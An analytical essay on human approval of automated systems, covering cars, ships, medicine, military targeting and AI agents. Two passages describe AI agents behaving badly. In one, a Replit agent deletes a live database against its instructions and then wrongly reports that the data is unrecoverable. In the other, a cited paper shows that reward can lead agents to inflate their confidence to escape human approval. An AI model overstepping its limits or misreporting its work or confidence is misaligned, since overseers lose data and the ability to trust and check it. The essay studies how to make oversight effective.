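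The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona, described earlier, involved a more advanced Uber test car with an employee behind the wheel as a backup. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, so it failed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified the danger but waited a second before responding, a delay meant to prevent needless braking. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

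The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management, including its weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had designed both the car's behaviour and the driver's job. Only the driver was held criminally accountable, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023 and receiving three years' probation.

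A civil jury divided the blame differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida bent down to look for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and accepted some of the blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

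In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. The verdict shows that a driver's duty to supervise does not necessarily protect a company whose design or marketing encourages inattention, though it does not make manufacturers liable for every level 2 crash.

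### Liability that follows control

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle responsibility before a crash happens. Its central test is whether a car can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. If the government authorises it as self-driving, a named company becomes responsible for how it drives.

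Under the Act, the person in the driving seat of a car that may need to hand back control is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If a car never needs a user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

A handover changes these duties at a defined point. The car must alert the user noticeably, allow enough time to respond and keep driving safely in the meantime. If the time runs out, the user loses the immunity, but the car must still act safely if the user hasn't responded. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

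This division is much clearer than the one at level 2, because the person has no duty to monitor a car that is officially driving itself. The driver of a level 2 car has no such immunity. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested how well it works when a handover goes wrong.

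### Asleep on watch

Ships have relied on automatic steering for decades, and an officer on watch can face the same monotony as a driver supervising a level 2 car. On 22 May 2025, the container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground in Norway's Trondheim Fjord. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the 135-metre ship was travelling at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. None of the 16 crew was hurt. The second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch, and prosecutors charged him with negligent navigation.

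Larger cargo ships must carry a bridge watch alarm, which detects when the officer on watch has stopped responding. The officer has to press a button or show other activity at set intervals, usually between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't respond, a light flashes, an alarm sounds on the bridge, and another then alerts the captain or a second officer elsewhere on the ship. At 16 knots, a ship covers about 6 kilometres in 12 minutes, so the longest interval may be too long in a fjord.

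The alarm on the *NCL Salten* could not help because it was off before the grounding, which an inspection confirmed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). The officer's duty was clear, but people can fall asleep even when their duty is clear. A fair division of blame also depends on who switched the alarm off and whether the company checked that crews used it.

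Automation played a more definite part in the loss of the fishing vessel *Stian-Andre* in 2020. The vessel was following a preset route and needed no action from its skipper, who fell asleep. The NSIA's *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre outside Øksfjord* (2021) lists sleep deprivation, the time of day and grogginess after waking as contributing factors. The Norwegian investigators thought that steering manually near the port would have helped to prevent this, because it demands more attention.

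An alarm leaves the automation in place but requires the officer on watch to press a button to show that they are awake. After the skipper of the small cargo ship *Nora Victoria* fell asleep in 2014, the AIBN's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) recommended that Norway require this kind of protection on cargo ships under 150 gross tonnage, which did not have to carry an alarm. An officer can press the button without understanding the traffic, however, so a response is better evidence that they are awake than that they are keeping a proper lookout.

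### A code for ships without a crew on the bridge

Moving the watch ashore or giving it to software is one way to deal with sleepiness among watchkeepers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for ships operated in these ways in May 2026, and the text appears in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). In remote operation, people control functions of the ship from elsewhere, usually a control centre on land. A function is autonomous if software decides what to do under specified conditions without human intervention.

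A single ship can combine these arrangements. For example, software might navigate in open water, a person ashore might take over near a port, and a crew on board might look after the engines. The operator has to record who or what performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. The code applies only to ships that use autonomous or remotely operated technology to supplement or replace work the crew would otherwise do, not to every ship with better automation.

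Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master need not be on board, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Requiring a master prevents a gap in responsibility, but it could also create a moral crumple zone, where a master ashore is blamed for a failure they had too little information or time to prevent.

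To prevent this, the code calls for "ample time" and enough information for people to understand the situation before they take over, but it does not specify how much time. If a remote operator needed the 15 to 30 minutes of preparation that Bainbridge described for plant operators, a ship travelling at 16 knots would cover 7 to 15 kilometres in that time. Near the coast, the operator may therefore need to follow the voyage long before a problem arises.

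A harder demand is that people responsible for autonomous functions should always be able and prepared to take over without risk to the task. Evidence on the out-of-the-loop problem makes this doubtful for someone who has been watching a reliable system for hours. Each ship therefore also needs at least one fallback state, a planned condition to enter when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. It might hold its position in open water or anchor near the coast. The fallback state must avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment, and the ship should notify its operators when it enters this state.

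Under the code, software should be explainable at every stage of its life and for all its decisions, so that relevant staff have an "appropriate understanding". Taken literally, this is stricter than aviation's approach to TCAS, which gives advisories without reasons, but the code does not define how much understanding is appropriate. It is more precise about records, requiring the ship to keep data for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct its operation, including remote commands and automated decisions.

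A centre ashore needs a separate staffing document for each ship it operates, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review. This guards against an employer gradually giving each operator more ships than they have time to understand.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The IMO planned to agree in December 2026 on how to collect evidence from its use, to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and to bring it into force in January 2032. Until then, each country decides whether and how to apply the code.

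### What each form of transport demands of people

| | Aircraft | Road vehicles | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | About 5 seconds for a TCAS advisory | Often a second or two in an emergency | Often minutes, but less near land or other traffic |
| Operator's training | Professional, with simulator practice | A driving licence, often with no training in the automation | Professional, with remote operation as a new skill |
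| Safe fallback | Keep flying on backup systems until landing | Stop, preferably away from traffic | Slow down, hold position or anchor, depending on the location |
| Who answers | Pilots and controllers, under rules that move duties between them | The driver at level 2, or a company when an authorised British car drives itself | The human master, even if ashore |

Airline pilots have little time to respond to a collision alert, but they can practise a single response until it is almost automatic. This would not work for ordinary drivers, who meet many kinds of hazard and rarely practise taking over from automation. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can take 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a handover. Cars therefore need either a driver who stays involved or automation that can bring the car to safety without one.

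Crews and remote operators usually have more time to make decisions than pilots or drivers do, so human approval is more practical at sea than in a cockpit or on a motorway. But long quiet periods make it easier to fall asleep or lose track of the traffic, and a large ship needs a long distance to stop or turn. A remote operator may also lose the connection just when the ship needs help, so the fallback has to work without the operator.

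Stopping is easiest for a car, though a stationary car in a motorway lane is dangerous. A ship may be able to wait offshore, but drifting towards rocks is no safer than continuing. An airliner in flight has no equivalent option, which is one reason aviation spends so much on redundant equipment and trained crews. The MCAS accidents happened when a function that depended on one sensor undermined that protection.

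Aviation also separates learning from blame more carefully. The BFU stated that its only aim was to prevent future accidents, and it identified failures by managers and regulators as well as by the controller and the Tupolev's crew. Courts can still assign guilt separately, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the company that ran air traffic control in Zurich, including managers. In the *NCL Salten* and Uber cases, by contrast, prosecutors charged the person on watch. Britain's new law improves on this for self-driving cars by making the company responsible while its system is in control. Shipping insists on a human master, which gives victims and investigators a person to hold to account, but blaming the master is fair only if he or she could have prevented the accident.

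## Medicine, military targeting and AI agents

A doctor, a military commander or the user of an AI agent, like a ship's master ashore, may be held responsible for something a machine prepared. Organisations often try to make such work safe by requiring a person to approve what the machine proposes. Approval adds safety if that person can recognise a bad proposal and has time to stop it, but otherwise it mainly determines who is blamed.

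### AI that advises doctors and AI that acts alone

Most medical AI advises a clinician, for example by marking suspicious areas on a scan. A few systems act alone on a narrow task. One, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. A clinic assistant takes the photographs, and the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91 per cent of the rest.

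Asking a family doctor to approve each result would add little, because few family doctors are trained to read these photographs. Mistakes are also fairly easy to contain. A false alarm leads to a specialist's examination, and patients repeat the test regularly, so a later test may find disease the software missed.

Human approval can also be temporary. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acted alone. If they found no serious errors in 250 independent cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors was below about 1 in 83. That is weak evidence of safety for a medicine that could kill someone, so it makes sense that the pilot excluded riskier drugs such as strong painkillers.

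### Results from breast screening

The best evidence on AI that advises clinicians comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

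| Outcome | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last result, published in January 2026, is the most informative about safety because it covers cancers diagnosed between screenings. These had either been missed or grown quickly, whereas some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the patient. The difference between screening with and without AI was too small to show that AI reduced the cancers diagnosed between screenings, but the trial did show that AI was not meaningfully worse, with 44 per cent fewer readings. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports using AI to decide how much human attention a scan gets, but not to replace radiologists.

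The German PRAIM study, published in 2025, gives some idea of what radiologists and software each contribute. It covered about 463,000 women but was not randomised. If a radiologist judged a scan normal and the software found it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also pursued some scans that the software had labelled normal, which led to about 1,900 recalls and 20 diagnoses. Human review therefore caught real errors by the software, but it took about 95 recalls to find each cancer, compared with about three for the alerts.

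The alert reverses the usual arrangement. The radiologist makes a judgement and the machine then checks it, as Fitts recommended. This makes automation bias less likely, because the radiologist looks for cancer before the alert appears.

### Wrong advice, explanations and lost skills

A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested how wrong advice from a chatbot affects doctors' diagnoses. Researchers gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received correct advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. The doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice despite their training. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the faulty advice was worse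 than none.

Explanations have not reliably solved this problem. In a 2025 study, sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw an AI model's estimate. Adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it. Explanations have had similarly mixed results in other kinds of work.

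An AI's error may also be an omission, which leaves the person checking its answer with nothing to reject. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested four language models for such omissions using 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When told to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

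A doctor who checked only the assessment of the nodule could find it correct and approve a dangerous report. People, like the AI, can miss what they aren't looking for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83 per cent of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. A reviewer with the same narrow task as the AI may therefore miss the same things. In a test with 24 simulated scenarios, a separate AI check with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding. The method still needs a clinical trial, but the result suggests giving the reviewer a different question from the one the AI answered.

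Reviewers can also lose the skill that makes their approval valuable. A study published in 2025 covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared different patients before and after, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Still, the drop fits Bainbridge's account of fading skills, and it matters most when the AI fails.

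### Who answers for a medical error?

In the United States, a doctor who follows bad AI advice can be liable for malpractice if a reasonably careful doctor would not have followed it. A hospital may be liable for its own negligence or that of its employees. Patients can sue the software's maker under product liability law, although federal law blocks many of these claims for devices that have passed the strictest form of approval. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so it is unclear how they will divide liability.

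US device law also relies on clinicians' ability to check software's advice. Under a law passed in 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. One condition of this exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption gives companies a reason to make advice transparent, but clinicians may still not have time to check it.

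When software works autonomously, there may be no clinician who made the diagnosis. The American Medical Association has argued that developers should be liable for such systems, and the maker of LumineticsCore has accepted responsibility for its software's diagnoses. Holding the developer liable puts responsibility on those with more influence over the diagnosis than a family doctor who cannot read the images. But this arrangement depends partly on the company's commitment, since no general US rule transfers malpractice liability to the makers of autonomous AI.

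In Europe, national law determines whether a doctor or hospital was negligent. A new EU directive on product liability covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured patient must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proving this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link under certain conditions. The doctor's approval therefore does not automatically protect the manufacturer.

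### How haste weakens review of military targets

A military reviewer with several hours can request a new satellite image or call someone who knows the site, but one with two minutes can do little more than read the file on the screen. Shortening the review therefore tends to remove independent information first, even if every approval step is formally kept.

The Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On 23 March, its software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

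The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad. The crew also lacked some of its communications equipment, so it had a poor view of the wider air traffic. Waiting would probably have helped, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the software would have reclassified the aircraft, but the crew thought a missile was approaching and had a strong reason not to wait.

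On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to be fired. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. If this account is right, a person approved the launch without realising it.

A US Defense Science Board review noted that operators were trained to trust the software, and that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks. Even a tiny error rate can be unacceptable when almost everything in the sky is friendly. If the software mistook 1 in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft.

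### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children, although counts differ. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

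In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible for the strike on the school and had committed a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to verify the target and acted recklessly (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*), and that the school building was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, though an initial military review reportedly found that US forces had probably carried out the strike.

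The explanation that blames old intelligence and over-reliance on AI is less certain. It comes mainly from anonymous officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described several failures:

- The military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.
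- Staff used Maven, a planning system made by the company Palantir, to condense much of the work on target lists from hours into minutes.
- Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why.
- The Pentagon had cut the Central Command team that helps prevent civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site.

Independent evidence supports part of this account. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the military compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Several other outlets repeated the officials' account, but their reports do not independently confirm what happened inside the Pentagon. The UN report describes the intelligence differently, stating that the United States had information suggesting a senior commander was at the site.

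The published evidence does not show that AI chose to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and notes that, according to the head of Central Command, people kept final authority over targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company later added a function that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

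The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In September, officials said that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the report was still unreleased on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

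### Many approvals from one wrong record

If the officials' account is right, the school passed through a process that normally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The value of several approvals depends on how independent they are. Three reviewers who each catch half of all wrong targets would together miss only 1 in 8 if their checks were independent. If they all relied on the same record and so made the same mistakes, they would miss half, as many as a single reviewer would.

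The account also suggests that nobody had a clear duty to check whether the record was current. Some staff thought Maven would do it, while Palantir regarded the data as the government's responsibility. A commander who signed the final order may have had full authority but no independent sign that anything was wrong. The military could fix this by naming someone to confirm the present use of every building from a recent image and giving that person the power to delay the strike.

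Slower review would not prevent every mistake. In 1988, long before current AI, the overwhelmed crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Such checks can keep later strikes from repeating the same error.

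### US policy on human judgement

The main US policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise this judgement beforehand by choosing where, when and against what a weapon can operate, so they need not approve every shot.

The directive requires interfaces that trained operators can easily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address the confusion over automatic mode in the Hornet case. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review if a person supervises them.

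The directive sets no minimum review time and does not define the appropriate level of judgement. It applies to weapons, whereas Maven helps people plan, so a commander could approve a target after a hurried review without any weapon having acted autonomously. The law of war still requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets, so the directive's lack of a time limit does not excuse a careless check.

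### Too many requests for approval

AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and the user spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than eight hours. The user will probably stop reading the actions properly or switch the checks off.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this does not prove carelessness, but a long run of harmless requests gives people little reason to examine the next one. The Straits Times describes an eight-month study at a US technology company, in which generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

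Asking for approval only at critical steps makes more sense. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its developer interface looked irreversible. At that rate, the agent with 1,000 actions would need approval for about eight, and the user could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. The figure is approximate because an AI model classified the actions, and a company's own agents may do riskier work.

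Designers can reduce the number of critical steps too. They can run an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it cannot reach other files or systems, and keep backups that it cannot delete. In July 2025, a programming agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to change anything. Its output wrongly stated that the data could not be restored. A rule in the database that blocked changes would have been safer than an instruction to the agent. Designers also should not rely on the agent to judge which actions are reversible.

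A person who approves an AI agent's steps one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them. Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but emailing the file's contents to a stranger is not. The person who approves the email needs to see where its contents came from.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026, called the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It has four parts:

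- Assess the risks beforehand and limit what the agent can do and reach.
- Make people meaningfully accountable for it.
- Use technical controls, test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards.
- Give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

The framework advises organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Unusual behaviour by the agent can also trigger a request for approval. Requests should be short and clear enough for a person to judge, and organisations should check whether the oversight still works. The framework notes that approval may fail because of automation bias.

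The framework also divides duties among managers, product teams, security staff, users and outside suppliers. This is more useful than naming one person who approves everything. But it leaves each organisation to decide which actions are critical and how many requests a person can handle, and it creates no new penalties for those that choose badly.

### Can an agent report when it needs help?

An organisation could reduce the number of requests by letting an agent act alone when it is confident. For example, the agent reports its chance of success and needs approval only if the figure is below 80 per cent. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that an agent under such a rule cannot fully achieve three aims at once:

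- **Helpfulness:** it always selects the most valuable action.
- **Calibration:** its reported confidence equals its true chance of success on each task.
- **Autonomy:** it always clears the threshold and acts without human approval.

The proof assumes that on some tasks, the most valuable action has a chance of success below the threshold. Suppose the best action has a 60 per cent chance. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated selects it and reports 60 per cent confidence. That is below the 80 per cent threshold, so the agent cannot act alone. It can keep any two of the aims, but must give up the third by asking for help, exaggerating its confidence or choosing a safer but less valuable action, if there is one.

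This part of the result is close to a matter of definition. The more useful part concerns incentives, and it also assumes that the overseer cannot see the agent's true chance of success. Suppose training rewards the agent both for accurate confidence and for acting alone. Lovén and colleagues write its reward as

reward = −w(r − p)² + aRq(r)

where p is the true chance of success, r is the reported chance and R is the value of the task. The term q(r) is 1 if the report clears the threshold and 0 if it does not. The weights w and a set the importance of accuracy and autonomy. For a threshold t above p, exaggerating pays when

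aR > w(t − p)²

With w = 1, aR = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.8, an agent with a 75 per cent chance of success benefits from reporting 80 per cent, because it loses 0.0025 by exaggerating and gains 0.01. With a 60 per cent chance, it would lose 0.04, so an honest report is better. If aR were 0.1, the agent would benefit from exaggerating in both cases.

The overseer can respond by raising the threshold to

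t = m + √(aR/w)

where m is the lowest chance of success that the overseer is willing to accept. If m is 0.8 and aR is 0.01, the new threshold is 0.9. Agents with a chance between 80 and 90 per cent exaggerate to reach it, and those below 80 do not. The reports are still inaccurate, but the right actions go ahead. If aR is 0.1, the formula gives about 1.12, which is impossible because no report can exceed 1. The overseer would then have to reduce the reward for autonomy or use another method.

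### What the trilemma does not show

The theorem rules out a perfect score on all three aims but does not rule out a good balance of them. The approval rule is meant to make an agent give up some autonomy by asking for help on its hardest tasks. The theorem's incentive result applies when the reward depends on both accurate confidence and approval, so it does not show that every existing agent exaggerates. The formula for the new threshold assumes that every task has the same value.

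The definition of calibration is strict as well. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95 per cent chance of success and half have a 75 per cent chance. If the agent reports 85 per cent every time, its reports are right on average and always clear the threshold, but they don't help the overseer find the harder tasks. Common calibration tests would miss this. Even steady exaggeration takes many tasks to detect. By the paper's bound, about 600 comparable tasks are enough to detect a 10-point exaggeration, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real exaggeration.

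Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive with a small language model on 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model produced up to 32 answers to each question, and a program selected the one with the highest reward. A strong reward for clearing the threshold raised the selected answers' calibration error by 41 per cent compared with no such reward. When the threshold was 0.7, about 66 per cent of selected answers to the hard questions had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 per cent without selection.

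Two other small models showed the same pattern. But the program made the selections and had access to the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of reward favours, but does not show that an agent learns to exaggerate during training or does so in actual use.

The paper proposes two ways to keep the agent's confidence reports honest, and both give up some autonomy. An organisation can decide in advance which tasks go to a competent person and enforce that rule. Alternatively, a separate program can report the confidence, rewarded for accuracy and not for getting the action approved. That program needs to know as much about the agent's chance of success as the agent does, which may be hard to achieve. Sending hard tasks to a person helps only if that person does not approve everything.

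### Where approval is worth its cost

Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the reviewer is to catch an error. In all three settings, that likelihood depends heavily on the time and independent information the reviewer has.

| | Medicine | Military targeting | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo a mistake? | Sometimes, if a later test reveals it before serious harm | Not after a strike, though a delayed strike may still be possible | Often, but not after some payments, deletions or messages |
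| Time to review | Minutes or days for most scans, seconds in some emergencies | Hours or days for a planned target, about a minute for an incoming missile | Usually ample for one action, but little for each of thousands |
| Independent information | The patient, earlier scans and further tests | Recent images and local knowledge, if reviewers look beyond the shared database | Test results, system records and a separate check |
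| Where approval is most useful | Uncertain diagnoses and risky treatments | Planned strikes, particularly near civilians | Irreversible or unusually important steps |

The case for human approval is strongest for a planned strike on a building, because the harm is permanent, the building will not move and a recent image may reveal a mistake. If an attack plan includes too many targets to check properly, commanders should reduce the number of targets rather than the time spent checking each one. Approval is much less useful against an incoming missile, where commanders can better protect friendly aircraft by narrowing the software's criteria beforehand and using automatic fire only where the threat justifies it.

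A medical specialist's review is worth paying for when the diagnosis is uncertain or the treatment could do serious harm. Such a review is harder to justify for a narrow screening test that the software performs well and the available doctor cannot interpret. For AI agents, people should approve the few steps that backups and access limits cannot make safe.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers add safety by giving them some proposals with known errors, in a simulation if the real work is too dangerous. If reviewers of an agent's payments stop 80 of 100 faulty ones mixed in with thousands of good ones, their approval is valuable. If they stop only three, the organisation should give them fewer payments to review and better information. Until that works, it should not treat their approval as protection or blame them for the faulty payments they miss.
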